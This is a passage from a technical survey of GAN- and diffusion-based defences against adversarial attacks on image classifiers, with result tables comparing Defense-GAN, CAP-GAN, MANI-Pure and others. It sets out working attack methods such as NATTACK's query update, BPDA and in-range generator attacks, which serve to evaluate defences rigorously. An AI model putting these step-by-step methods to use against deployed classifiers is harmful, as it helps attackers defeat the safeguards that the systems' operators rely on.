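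Comparing training with and without a remedy gives stronger evidence that it helps than just using it in a defence. Liu and colleagues made that comparison for GanDef, and Liu and Hsieh made it for Rob-GAN's image quality. Wang and Yu fixed γ at 0.01 in all their experiments, so their results can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra generator steps.

The R₁ and R₂ penalties should be easiest to adopt in purifiers that begin with an ordinary GAN, since that part is trained as in image generation. Their effect on a classifier trained against an attacker network is harder to predict. A classifier's output has to change between classes, so it can't be flat everywhere, and a penalty that flattens it around the training images could make gradient attacks look weaker than they are.

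## Checking the claim that one defence protects any classifier

Researchers call a defence classifier-agnostic if it protects different classifiers without being rebuilt for each one. The term can cover three separate claims:

- The defence attaches to any classifier without retraining it.
- It helps classifiers with different architectures about equally.
- Its security doesn't depend on which classifier it protects.

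Samangouei and colleagues wrote that Defense-GAN works with any classifier without changing its structure or training. They qualified this by saying that retraining should be unnecessary if the GAN represents the data well enough. A defence that is easy to attach to a classifier may still protect it badly.

### Which defences attach to any classifier

A purifier takes an image and outputs another of the same size, so it fits in front of any classifier that accepts images of that size. When a defence trains the classifier itself, the protection is in that classifier's weights, so a defender who switches to a new architecture has to train the new classifier from scratch.

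| Defence | Attaches without retraining the classifier | Needs a classifier for its own training |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN, Invert-and-Classify, Cowboy | Yes | No |
| APE-GAN | Yes | Yes, to make the attacked images |
| Attacker networks, GanDef, Robustness-via-Synthesis | No | Yes, the one they protect |
| Rob-GAN, AutoGAN | No, the discriminator is the classifier | Not applicable |

APE-GAN trains on FGSM images, and generating those images requires a classifier's gradient. The trained generator can be attached to any classifier, but the perturbations it has learned to remove may depend on which classifier supplied the gradients.

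*The Power of Many* is a partial exception, because a defender can reuse its generator, but each new classifier still needs training.

### Defense-GAN in front of four classifiers

Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN with four small classifiers. A, B and C are convolutional networks, and D has only fully connected layers. The attacker trained a surrogate with architecture B or E and ran FGSM on it with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. E is D without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They ran the defence with 200 search steps and ten restarts, and trained its classifiers on reconstructions. The table compares Defense-GAN with no defence and with adversarial training on FGSM images at the same budget.

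| Classifier / surrogate | MNIST: none | MNIST: Defense-GAN | MNIST: adversarial training | Fashion-MNIST: none | Fashion-MNIST: Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / B | 63.4% | 93.1% | 96.5% | 51.3% | 58.6% | 73.9% |
| A / E | 54.3% | 91.4% | 96.7% | 36.5% | 47.9% | 69.5% |
| B / B | 28.2% | 90.6% | 20.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 31.8% |
| B / E | 21.3% | 88.4% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 37.2% | 26.2% |
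| C / B | 66.5% | 93.6% | 98.3% | 26.4% | 52.9% | 77.9% |
| C / E | 80.5% | 92.2% | 98.4% | 20.7% | 48.7% | 75.0% |
| D / B | 46.4% | 92.7% | 76.7% | 45.4% | 57.8% | 61.7% |
| D / E | 39.3% | 91.6% | 76.8% | 25.4% | 40.1% | 50.9% |

On MNIST, Defense-GAN's accuracy stays between 88.4% and 93.6%, while that of adversarial training ranges from 11.2% to 98.4%. Defense-GAN's gain varies from 12 to 67 points because the accuracies of the undefended classifiers differ widely. A fairer measure is the share of clean accuracy that each classifier keeps under attack. With Defense-GAN, this share is between 92% and 94% in all eight cases, which is good evidence that it protects classifiers about equally well on MNIST.

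Defense-GAN's benefit was even across classifiers but not always the largest. On MNIST, adversarial training did better for classifiers A and C, but on B it left accuracy below that of the undefended network. Samangouei and colleagues noted how much the results of adversarial training varied between architectures but didn't establish why. They trained with one-step attacks, so the comparison doesn't cover the stronger PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

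MagNet, another purifier in the same tests, gave much less consistent results. It passes each image through autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild clean images, and is just as easy to add to a classifier as Defense-GAN. On MNIST its accuracy ranged from 46% to 76%, and in the C / E case it was lower than with no defence (67.6% against 80.5%).

Defense-GAN's advantage largely disappears on Fashion-MNIST. Its accuracy falls to between 37.2% and 58.6%, and the classifiers keep only 45% to 66% of their clean accuracy. Adversarial training does better in six of the eight cases. Part of the fall comes from the size of the attack, since Samangouei and colleagues say a budget of 0.3 makes these clothing images hard even for people to recognise. In a separate test with 400 search steps and a budget of 0.1, Defense-GAN scored 98.6% on MNIST and 88.4% on Fashion-MNIST. The smaller budget narrows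 the gap between the datasets from about 42 points to 10.

### What retraining on reconstructions shows

The next table compares the accuracy of a classifier trained on original images with that of one trained on reconstructions. Both are tested on clean images that Defense-GAN has processed with ten restarts. The gap in accuracy roughly measures how far the defence falls short of working without retraining the classifier.

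| Search steps | MNIST: trained on originals | MNIST: trained on reconstructions | Fashion-MNIST: trained on originals | Fashion-MNIST: trained on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.4% | 92.7% | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| 200 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 83.7% | 91.5% |
| 800 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 88.3% | 95.9% |
| 1,600 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 91.3% | 96.4% |

On MNIST, the gap between a classifier trained on the generator's reconstructions and one trained on the original images has gone by 800 steps, but on Fashion-MNIST it is still 5 points at 1,600. The gap is much wider with few restarts. With 100 steps and a single start on Fashion-MNIST, the classifier trained on reconstructions scored 84% and the one trained on originals 56%. A generator tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, such as smoothing out a fabric's texture. A classifier trained on reconstructions can learn to allow for those mistakes,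 but one trained on originals has never seen them. Whether the defence works equally well with any classifier therefore depends on how well the generator covers the data.

The highest Fashion-MNIST figures are surprising because the classifier trained on reconstructions reached 96.4%, while none of the four undefended classifiers exceeded 93.5% on clean images. The classifier trained on reconstructions had a slightly different architecture, but a reconstruction can't contain information about the class that was missing from the image. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

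Retraining on reconstructions helps mainly on clean images. Under black-box attacks on Fashion-MNIST, classifiers trained on the original images did better than those trained on reconstructions in five of the eight cases, by up to eight points.

### How the benefit depends on the dataset

Lin and colleagues ran Defense-GAN on four datasets and compared it with their own version, which uses an encoder to start the search. The accuracies below are for clean images.

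| Dataset | No defence | Defense-GAN | With an encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| CelebA (two classes) | 97% | 89% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 81% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 44% | 66% |

On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN lowers the classifier's accuracy by more than half, even without an attack. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks on the classifier alone then lower accuracy by at most one more point. Defense-GAN seems to remove these perturbations, but its reconstruction also loses much of the information that identifies the object, which no change of classifier can recover. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also found Defense-GAN inaccurate on CIFAR-10, so they tested their attacks on MNIST instead.

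Newer purifiers can also be a poor match for a classifier. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, point out that classifiers often train on images with altered colours or angles, while diffusion models usually don't, because training on such images would teach them to generate unnatural pictures. A diffusion purifier may therefore make an unusual image look more like its own training data, and the classifier may then mislabel an image it would have labelled correctly.

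To test this, Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell about twice as much with diffusion purifiers as with their own purifier, an autoencoder that learns to restore clean images from attacked ones with missing patches. They also tested purifiers on datasets other than the ones used to train them, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With DiffPure, a widely used diffusion purifier, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 89% when the purifier had trained on CIFAR-10, but 69% when it had trained on CIFAR-100. On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was higher with the CIFAR-100 purifier, at 95% compared with 90%. That purifier probably changed the images less, which would have left clean images more intact but also removed less of the perturbations.

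Chen and Lu's autoencoder adapted better to a new dataset. It was trained only on CIFAR-10's tiny images, yet an ImageNet classifier protected by it reached 71% accuracy under attack and 78% on clean images, compared with 81% on clean images without a defence. The autoencoder makes small corrections to an image, which probably requires much less knowledge of the dataset than Defense-GAN needs to redraw the whole image from a short list of numbers. These results show that the autoencoder transfers between datasets, but they don't establish that it is secure, because all the attacks targeted the classifier alone.

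### Why security depends on the classifier too

A white-box attacker doesn't have to attack the purifier and classifier separately. If g is the purifier and f the classifier, the system's output is f(g(x)), and the chain rule gives the gradient of its loss:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The matrix J_g(x) describes how each pixel of the purified image changes with each pixel of the input. The other factor in the attack gradient describes how the loss changes with the purified image, and it comes entirely from the classifier. Replacing the classifier therefore changes the attack, even if the purifier stays the same. Athalye and colleagues note that following this gradient is often enough to defeat a defence with a smooth purifier.

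A purifier that protected every classifier would have to meet a very strict condition. Suppose that some permitted perturbation δ changes the purified image, so that g(x + δ) differs from g(x). Then there is a possible classifier that labels g(x) correctly and g(x + δ) wrongly, and that classifier is vulnerable. For a purifier with no randomness, security in front of every classifier that handles clean images correctly therefore requires

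$$g(x+\delta)=g(x)\quad\text{for every clean image } x \text{ and every permitted } \delta$$

Removing most of a perturbation isn't enough. The part that remains may be harmless to one classifier and cross another's boundary.

The same problem can arise with ordinary classifiers, not just those chosen as worst cases. In the earlier simplified case, the generator's range is a flat plane. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can move a clean image up to 1 along that plane, and the purifier leaves the movement unchanged. Measured along the plane, the image might lie 0.5 from one classifier's boundary and 2 from another's. The attack then succeeds against only the first classifier, though both may label every clean image correctly.

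Defense-GAN's consistent results on MNIST don't contradict this argument, because the black-box attacker ran FGSM on a surrogate and never followed gradients through the purifier. A white-box test with one classifier doesn't establish that the same purifier is secure with another, so a defender who changes the classifier has to repeat the test on the new combination.

### Recent purifiers in front of several classifiers

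*NADD* tests one diffusion purifier in front of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, Wide ResNets with 28 and 70 layers. The attack, PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ran for 200 steps and averaged its gradients over 20 random runs of the purifier. Accuracy was 59.5% with the smaller classifier and 60.0% with the larger one, compared with 46.8% and 51.1% for DiffPure. The NADD figures come from 512 images, which gives a sampling error of about two points, so its results with the two classifiers are effectively equal. But the two networks have nearly the same design, so this is a narrow test of whether the defence works with any classifier.

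*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested its purifier on a wider range of classifiers. The purifier adds more noise in the image frequencies where perturbations tend to concentrate, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Three of the five classifiers were versions of CLIP, which labels an image by matching it to text descriptions. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under PGD with the same ℓ∞ budget.

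| Classifier | Clean, no defence | Clean, MANI-Pure | PGD, MANI-Pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.7% | 94.1% | 91.0% |
| CLIP RN101 | 78.3% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| CLIP RN50 | 69.9% | 65.2% | 61.9% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 96.5% | 92.6% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 70.3% | 60.0% |

Huang and colleagues call the method versatile because it beat other purifiers in most of their comparisons, but it protected some classifiers much better than others. Of the five tested, the Wide ResNet was the most accurate on clean images but came fourth under attack. It kept 64% of its original accuracy, compared with 96% for the largest CLIP model. The PGD attack ran for only ten steps, so the high scores might be lower under a stronger attack.

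### Purifiers that learn from a classifier

Many recent purifiers use a classifier during training or cleaning, which makes them less independent. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) starts with a trained GAN that fills in missing parts of images. It then freezes the classifier and updates the purifier to lower the sum of two losses:

$$L=L_{\text{df}}+L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term is the GAN's original loss, and the second measures the classifier's errors on purified adversarial examples. This is adversarial training applied to the purifier. The classifier needs no retraining because its weights never change, but the purifier has learned to suit that particular classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also fine-tunes a purifier with a classification loss and reports higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images. *DBLP* (2025) describes another purifier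 with access to the classifier it protects, and gives that access as a reason to compare the purifier with adversarial training.

Such a purifier may still work well with other classifiers. *ADBM* (2024) reports a test of this, using a diffusion purifier trained on attacks against a 70-layer Wide ResNet. With a 28-layer Wide ResNet, it reached 52.9% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for a version trained for that classifier. With a vision transformer, a very different architecture, the figures were 43.2% and 45.1%. Retraining the purifier gained at most two points, whereas robust accuracy differed by eight to ten points between the two classifiers. The paper suggests that the purifier transfers because adversarial perturbations also transfer between classifiers.

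Other purifiers use the classifier while cleaning each image. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to guide a diffusion model. In the examples studied, confidence in the true label collapsed after 90 steps without guidance because the purifier had removed too much of the image. With guidance, confidence rose quickly at the start and the final label was correct. However, the researchers made these examples by attacking the unguided purifier, so an attacker who knew about the guidance might have found different examples.

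*NADD* warns that an attack can mislead the guidance used to purify an image. If a perturbation makes the classifier label a three as a seven, guidance towards the predicted class can push the image further into the region of sevens. The purifier then strengthens the attack it was meant to remove. How often this happens depends on how easily the attacker can fool that particular classifier.

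## Testing against black-box attackers

Early tests of GAN-based defences used only a few of the methods available to a black-box attacker. Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN with FGSM images generated on one undefended surrogate model at a time, and Lee and colleagues used a similar one-step test for their attacker-network defence.

### Why one surrogate and one step are too few

Lee and colleagues called their test an indirect attack. They took another undefended classifier and moved each image one step along that classifier's gradient:

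$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|_2}$$

This perturbation always has an ℓ2 size of ε. They sent the attacked images to three classifiers: one undefended, one trained on fast gradient attacks and one trained with their generator. They published the results only as curves, without exact accuracies. The curves resembled those from their direct attack, in which the generator-trained classifier was more robust than the one trained on fast gradient attacks. Accuracy fell no faster than under the direct attack.

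A one-step attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is, because the direction that raises the loss fastest can change as the image is perturbed. Wang and Yu ran FGSM and PGD on the same undefended CIFAR-10 surrogate and tested the resulting images on another undefended classifier. Its accuracy was 68.0% on the FGSM images and 22.9% on the PGD images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that FGSM was meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, and they advise against using it as the only attack in a test.

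The choice of surrogate matters as much, because an undefended surrogate represents an attacker who doesn't know how the defender trained the classifier. Carlini and colleagues reject that assumption even for black-box tests. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a replaceable secret, such as a key. The defender may keep the weights secret, but attackers will probably learn the training method before long.

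### What a sound test includes

A test that follows this reasoning has five parts:

1. Train surrogates by several methods, including the defender's own method with a different random seed.
2. Run both one-step and multi-step attacks on each surrogate, and send the images to the defended system.
3. Attack the whole defended system through queries, including any purifier. Use at least one score-based attack, which reads the system's probabilities, and one decision-based attack, which reads only its label.
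4. Send the surrogate images to an undefended classifier as well, to check that they can fool anything.
5. Count an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails.

The last rule gives the accuracy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

where a ranges over the attacks and the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one attack leaves 80% accuracy and another leaves 75%. If the second fools every image that the first does, the combined accuracy is 75%. If they fool entirely different images, it is only 55%. The lowest score in a table of separate attacks is therefore the most that a defence could keep against an attacker who tries them all.

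### Wang and Yu's matrix of surrogates and attacks

Wang and Yu did much of the surrogate part of such a test. They trained three surrogates with the same architecture as the targets but different random seeds. One was undefended, one was trained on PGD attacks and one was trained against a generator. They ran FGSM and ten-step PGD on each.

Wang and Yu also tested a classifier that used ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacked images made on fixed, pretrained models to the training set. Because the perturbations come from other networks, the method resembles training against a surrogate attack. They made these images on one undefended model, using FGSM, PGD and a one-step attack towards the least likely class. Using several source models might have worked better.

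The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/256.

| Surrogate and attack | Undefended | Trained on PGD attacks | Trained against a generator | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.6% | 75.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% |
| Undefended, FGSM | 68.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| Undefended, PGD | 22.9% | 74.2% | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| PGD-trained, FGSM | 77.1% | 57.7% | 77.2% | 68.8% |
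| PGD-trained, PGD | 75.1% | 55.7% | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Generator-trained, FGSM | 73.3% | 73.3% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| Generator-trained, PGD | 55.3% | 73.1% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

The undefended, PGD-trained and generator-trained classifiers are each least accurate on PGD images made using a copy of themselves. If the attacker assumes the classifier is undefended, accuracy is 79.5% for the generator-trained classifier and 74.2% for the PGD-trained one. If the attacker knows the training method, accuracy falls to 66.7% and 55.7%, respectively.

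Hiding the training method is weak protection against a black-box attacker, although Wang and Yu suggest it could be an important part of a defence. There are only a few common training methods, so an attacker can train a surrogate model with each. An attacker who can send even a few queries can then see which surrogate's adversarial images fool the defended model.

On images from the PGD-trained surrogate, the generator-trained classifier scores 74.0% under PGD and the undefended one scores 75.1%, so training against a generator gave no measurable protection from those images. The undefended column is a useful check because 74% looks respectable by itself.

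The generator-trained classifier's lead over the PGD-trained one also comes from its higher clean accuracy. Under its most damaging surrogate attack, each classifier keeps about three quarters of its clean accuracy. The lead disappeared when Wang and Yu repeated the experiment with a ResNet ten times as wide. The lowest score was then 68.8% for the PGD-trained classifier and 62.7% for the generator-trained one. On CIFAR-100 with the same network, the lowest scores were 49.8% and 40.3%, respectively. Wang and Yu describe the methods' relative strengths as similar to those with the smaller network, which is fair for most of the surrogates but not for the worst case.

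A trained attacker network can also generate the transferred images. A large generator trained against one undefended CIFAR-10 classifier cut another's accuracy to 14.7%, compared with 22.9% under PGD. When the attacks were transferred between two generator-trained classifiers, PGD was stronger, with accuracy at 66.7% under PGD and 72.2% under the generator.

### When the defender's own copy is not the strongest surrogate

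On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the choice of surrogate made little difference to accuracy, and the PGD-trained and generator-trained classifiers both stayed between 95.0% and 97.1% under all six surrogate attacks. The surrogate had a large effect on SVHN, with a budget of 0.05, where attacks from PGD-trained surrogates were the strongest against every classifier.

| Surrogate and attack on SVHN | Trained against a generator | Ensemble adversarial training |
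|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| Undefended, FGSM | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Undefended, PGD | 88.0% | 93.9% |
| PGD-trained, FGSM | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| PGD-trained, PGD | 57.5% | 54.8% |
| Generator-trained, FGSM | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| Generator-trained, PGD | 81.7% | 93.2% |

On SVHN, testing the generator-trained classifier with only an undefended surrogate and a copy of itself would give a lowest score of 81.7%. Adding the PGD-trained surrogate lowers that to 57.5%. Wang and Yu don't explain why SVHN differs from the other datasets, so there is no reliable way to predict which surrogate will be strongest.

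Neither generator-based training nor ensemble adversarial training was better overall. On MNIST, the generator-trained classifier did better in all six surrogate attacks. On both SVHN and CIFAR-10, it did better against PGD-trained surrogates and worse against the other two. The ensemble-trained classifier's success against undefended surrogates is unsurprising, since it was trained on images from an undefended model.

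The comparison also favours ensemble training in one respect. Wang and Yu tested the generator-trained classifier against attacks made using a copy of itself, but they didn't include a surrogate made by ensemble training. Ensemble training's lowest CIFAR-10 score, 67.4%, might have been lower if they had.

Ensemble training did much worse when the attacker had the weights. White-box PGD cut its accuracy to 0% on MNIST, 2.7% on SVHN and 11.4% on CIFAR-10. The same MNIST classifier had scored at least 88.1% against every surrogate because the surrogate attacks missed its many adversarial examples.

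### Query attacks on a classifier trained against a generator

Queries let an attacker search for those missed examples without a surrogate. Li, Li and colleagues tested this on Wang and Yu's own CIFAR-10 classifier. Their attack, described by Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, looks for a whole distribution of successful perturbations around an image. It keeps a running centre μ and repeats four steps:

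1. Draw 300 random noise patterns u and add each, scaled by σ, to μ.
2. Turn the results into images and clip them to the perturbation budget.
3. Query the classifier and compute a loss for each image, which is lower when the correct label's lead over the best wrong label is smaller.
4. Standardise the losses and move μ towards the noise patterns that gave low ones.

With b patterns, standardised losses f̂ and step size η, the update is

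$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t-\frac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\hat f_i\,u_i$$

The formula resembles Ilyas and colleagues' gradient estimate. The main difference is that NATTACK clips the images before querying the model with them, so each loss comes from an image the attacker could use. It also averages the loss over a region, which helps when the loss changes too abruptly for the gradient at one point to be reliable.

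On a different defended classifier, Ilyas and colleagues' attack succeeded 42.3% of the time. Clipping before the query raised this to 54.7%, changing how the search represents pixels raised it to 83.3%, and standardising the losses raised it to 90.9%.

The next table gives attack success rates on images that each classifier labelled correctly before the attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The accuracy in brackets is the share of all images that the classifier would still label correctly, calculated from the success rate and clean accuracy. ZOO is another score-based attack that estimates gradients numerically.

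| Attack | Trained against a generator (90.9% clean) | Trained on PGD attacks (87.3% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| White-box gradient attack | 48.9% (46.5%) | 46.9% (46.4%) |
| ZOO | 76.4% (21.5%) | 16.9% (72.5%) |
| Ilyas and colleagues' attack | 53.7% (42.1%) | 40.3% (52.1%) |
| NATTACK | 98.3% (1.5%) | 47.9% (45.5%) |

NATTACK reduced the generator-trained classifier's accuracy to about 1.5%, although accuracy never fell below 66.7% in the surrogate tests. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that training against a generator protects a classifier from black-box attackers. All three query attacks also lowered accuracy more than the white-box gradient attack did, which suggests gradient masking. The PGD-trained classifier, Mądry and colleagues' own model, was far more robust.

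The attack's standard limit of 600 rounds with 300 samples each allows 180,000 queries per image, and Li and colleagues tuned the settings further for images on which the standard settings failed. A service that limits queries could stop many of these searches. But a query limit would protect any classifier, so this protection wouldn't be due to the generator.

Li and colleagues also found that most adversarial examples made for one defended network failed against networks with other defences. This helps explain why surrogate tests can make a defence look robust.

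### Query attacks on purifiers

In *CAP-GAN*, Kang, Tran and colleagues (2021) ran score-based attacks on two GAN-based purifiers, APE-GAN and their own CAP-GAN. Both clean an image in a single pass, but CAP-GAN learns to preserve the classifier's outputs as well as the pixels. It trains alongside a second generator that turns clean images into attacked ones, so that an image converted one way and back should match the original.

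They used two query attacks, SPSA and Square Attack. SPSA estimates a gradient from the system's scores, much as Ilyas and colleagues' attack does. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) used SPSA to find adversarial examples in many defences that had seemed robust. Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, without estimating a gradient. According to *Purify++* (2023), it has become a standard test for both purifiers and adversarial training.

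The results below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Attack | APE-GAN | CAP-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Surrogate, FGSM | 67.5% | 82.7% |
| Surrogate, PGD with 40 steps | 72.3% | 84.4% |
| Surrogate, 20 steps with momentum | 61.5% | 82.0% |
| SPSA | 51.3% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack, 1 restart | 33.6% | 53.1% |
| Square Attack, 5 restarts | 24.0% | 43.6% |

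The surrogate tests suggest that CAP-GAN removes almost all the damage, but Square Attack with five restarts roughly halves its accuracy. Testing with SPSA alone would have missed most of this weakness. Accuracy was still falling as restarts increased, so even 43.6% may overstate its robustness.

PGD was weaker than FGSM in these surrogate tests, whereas it was stronger in most of Wang and Yu's. A multi-step attack can fit its images too closely to the surrogate, so they transfer less well. The strongest surrogate attack used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Kang and colleagues found that surrogate images with a budget of 8 didn't reliably fool the undefended target, so they repeated the tests with budgets of up to 32.

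Neither set of query experiments includes a decision-based attack on a GAN-based defence, and neither covers Defense-GAN or GanDef. The results therefore can't be used to infer how well those two defences resist query attacks.

### When surviving a query attack proves little

*PuriDefense* (2024) reports that purifiers without randomness can make query attacks faster, and that one of them lost much of its robust accuracy within 2,500 queries of Square Attack. Adding randomness to the purifier helped. The diffusion purifier in *ADBM* is also random. It lost hardly any accuracy to SPSA, to 5,000 steps of Square Attack, or to RayS, which needs only the predicted label. The surrogate attacks in the same experiments used undefended models, so they don't show what an attacker with a copy of the purifier could do.

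Randomness can stop a query attack without making the classifier more robust. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately worthless defence that adds slight random noise to the image and rounds the output probabilities to 0 or 1. Decision-based attacks fail because the noise keeps shifting the boundary they try to follow, and SPSA fails because the rounding hides the small changes in score it needs. Defense-GAN's searches start from random points, so randomness could also partly explain a good score against query attacks.

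Some recent defences aim only to disrupt the attacker's search for adversarial examples. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) alters the scores an attacker sees so that they don't reliably show how close an image is to fooling the classifier, but it leaves the predicted labels unchanged. In ImageNet tests, it beat earlier defences of this kind even when the attacks were adapted to it. However, any adversarial example that fooled the classifier before will still fool it, including one that an attacker found on a surrogate model without using the scores.

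## Testing against white-box attackers who know the defence

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and can also use the weights of the classifier and the defence. A good white-box attack should therefore leave accuracy no higher than a black-box attack with the same budget does. In the original Defense-GAN experiments, however, accuracy was higher under white-box attacks than under black-box attacks for every classifier.

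### Defense-GAN's original claim

Samangouei and colleagues ran three white-box attacks: FGSM, FGSM with a small random change first, and the Carlini-Wagner attack in ℓ2. On MNIST, Defense-GAN raised the accuracy of the four classifiers under attack from 1.7–33.1% to 91.6–98.9%. The attacker knew the random starting points of Defense-GAN's search, although hiding them made little difference.

Samangouei and colleagues attributed this resistance to the search for z. To follow the gradient of the whole system, an attacker has to differentiate through all L steps of the search. Let E(x, z) be the reconstruction error, η the step size, and M_t the matrix of derivatives of z after t steps with respect to the pixels of x. Each step moves z by −η∇_zE, so

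$$M_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,M_t-\eta\,C_t$$

H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of E with respect to z, and C_t is the matrix of mixed derivatives with respect to z and x. M_0 is zero because the starting point doesn't depend on the image. Each step multiplies M_t by I − ηH_t, and this factor is larger than 1 in directions where the error surface curves downwards. Growth of 10% a step would multiply the early contributions by about 190 million over 200 steps, and shrinkage of 10% a step would cut them to less than a billionth. Defense-GAN also keeps only the best of R searches, so a small change to the image can change which search is best and make the output jump.

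All of this makes the gradient hard to use, but adversarial examples may still exist. Samangouei and colleagues argue that a longer search adds robustness, reporting that classifier A kept 98.8% accuracy under FGSM with a 200-step search and 94.7% with a 25-step search. However, a 25-step search also lowers accuracy on clean images, so the lower figure may be unrelated to gradients.

The next table compares their white-box and black-box results for FGSM with ε = 0.3. The black-box ranges cover the two surrogates.

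| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 91.4–93.1% | 87.9% | 47.9–58.6% |
| B | 95.6% | 88.4–90.6% | 62.9% | 37.2–49.4% |
| C | 98.9% | 92.2–93.6% | 89.6% | 48.7–52.9% |
| D | 98.0% | 91.6–92.7% | 87.5% | 40.1–57.8% |

The white-box attacker could have ignored the weights and used the images made with the surrogate instead. Classifier A's white-box accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is therefore at most about 48%, so the reported 87.9% is too high by at least about 40 points. On MNIST the gap is only five to eight points, but it is in the same direction in all eight comparisons.

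The Carlini-Wagner results are suspicious for a different reason. That attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, and could even turn a three into a seven. It should therefore always succeed, yet two of the classifiers kept 98.9% accuracy. Samangouei and colleagues ran it for 100 steps with a single value of the constant c, a much shorter search than Carlini and Wagner's own.

### Gradient masking and its signs

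Gradient masking makes gradients useless for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. A tiny change to a pixel of 0.45 doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM can't use it to choose a perturbation. But raising the pixel to 0.55 changes the output from 0 to 1, and an attacker who tries that change without using the gradient can still fool the classifier.

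Athalye and colleagues identify three ways a defence's design can cause this. It may include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may use randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, as in Defense-GAN's search. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. They broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

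They also list four signs of gradient masking:

- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack. Extra steps should only help, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

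Defense-GAN has the first and third signs. Every gradient-masking defence that Athalye and colleagues knew of had at least one of the four, but they warn that the list may be incomplete, so a defence with none of these signs could still be masking its gradients.

### Adversarial examples within the generator's range

Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN's assumption that attacked images lie outside the generator's range by looking for adversarial examples inside it. For each MNIST image x, they solved

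$$\min_z\;\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

where ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. Every candidate G(z) is in the range by construction. The attacker therefore has to differentiate through the generator only once per step, and never through the defender's search. With 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, the attack succeeded on every image.

A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged, so the classifier would receive the adversarial example. Because the reconstruction error would be zero, Defense-GAN's detection threshold wouldn't catch it either.

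The mean distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. These figures are the ℓ2 size divided by the number of pixels, so the ordinary ℓ2 sizes are about 2.1 and 1.45. Even with a perfect search, Defense-GAN would have forced the attacker to make changes only about 46% larger.

However, the same images failed against the real Defense-GAN because its search is inaccurate. The search rarely recovers the exact z that the attacker used, and the slightly different image it returns often gets the right label.

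### Approximating the gradient of the search

To attack the real search, Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the actual purifier g on the image but pretends, when computing the gradient, that g had returned the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the chain-rule formula for a purifier and classifier, this replaces the matrix J_g(x) with the identity. Each step of the attack has three parts:

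1. Purify the current image as the defender would.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the purified image.
3. Use that gradient to change the original image, and keep it within the budget.

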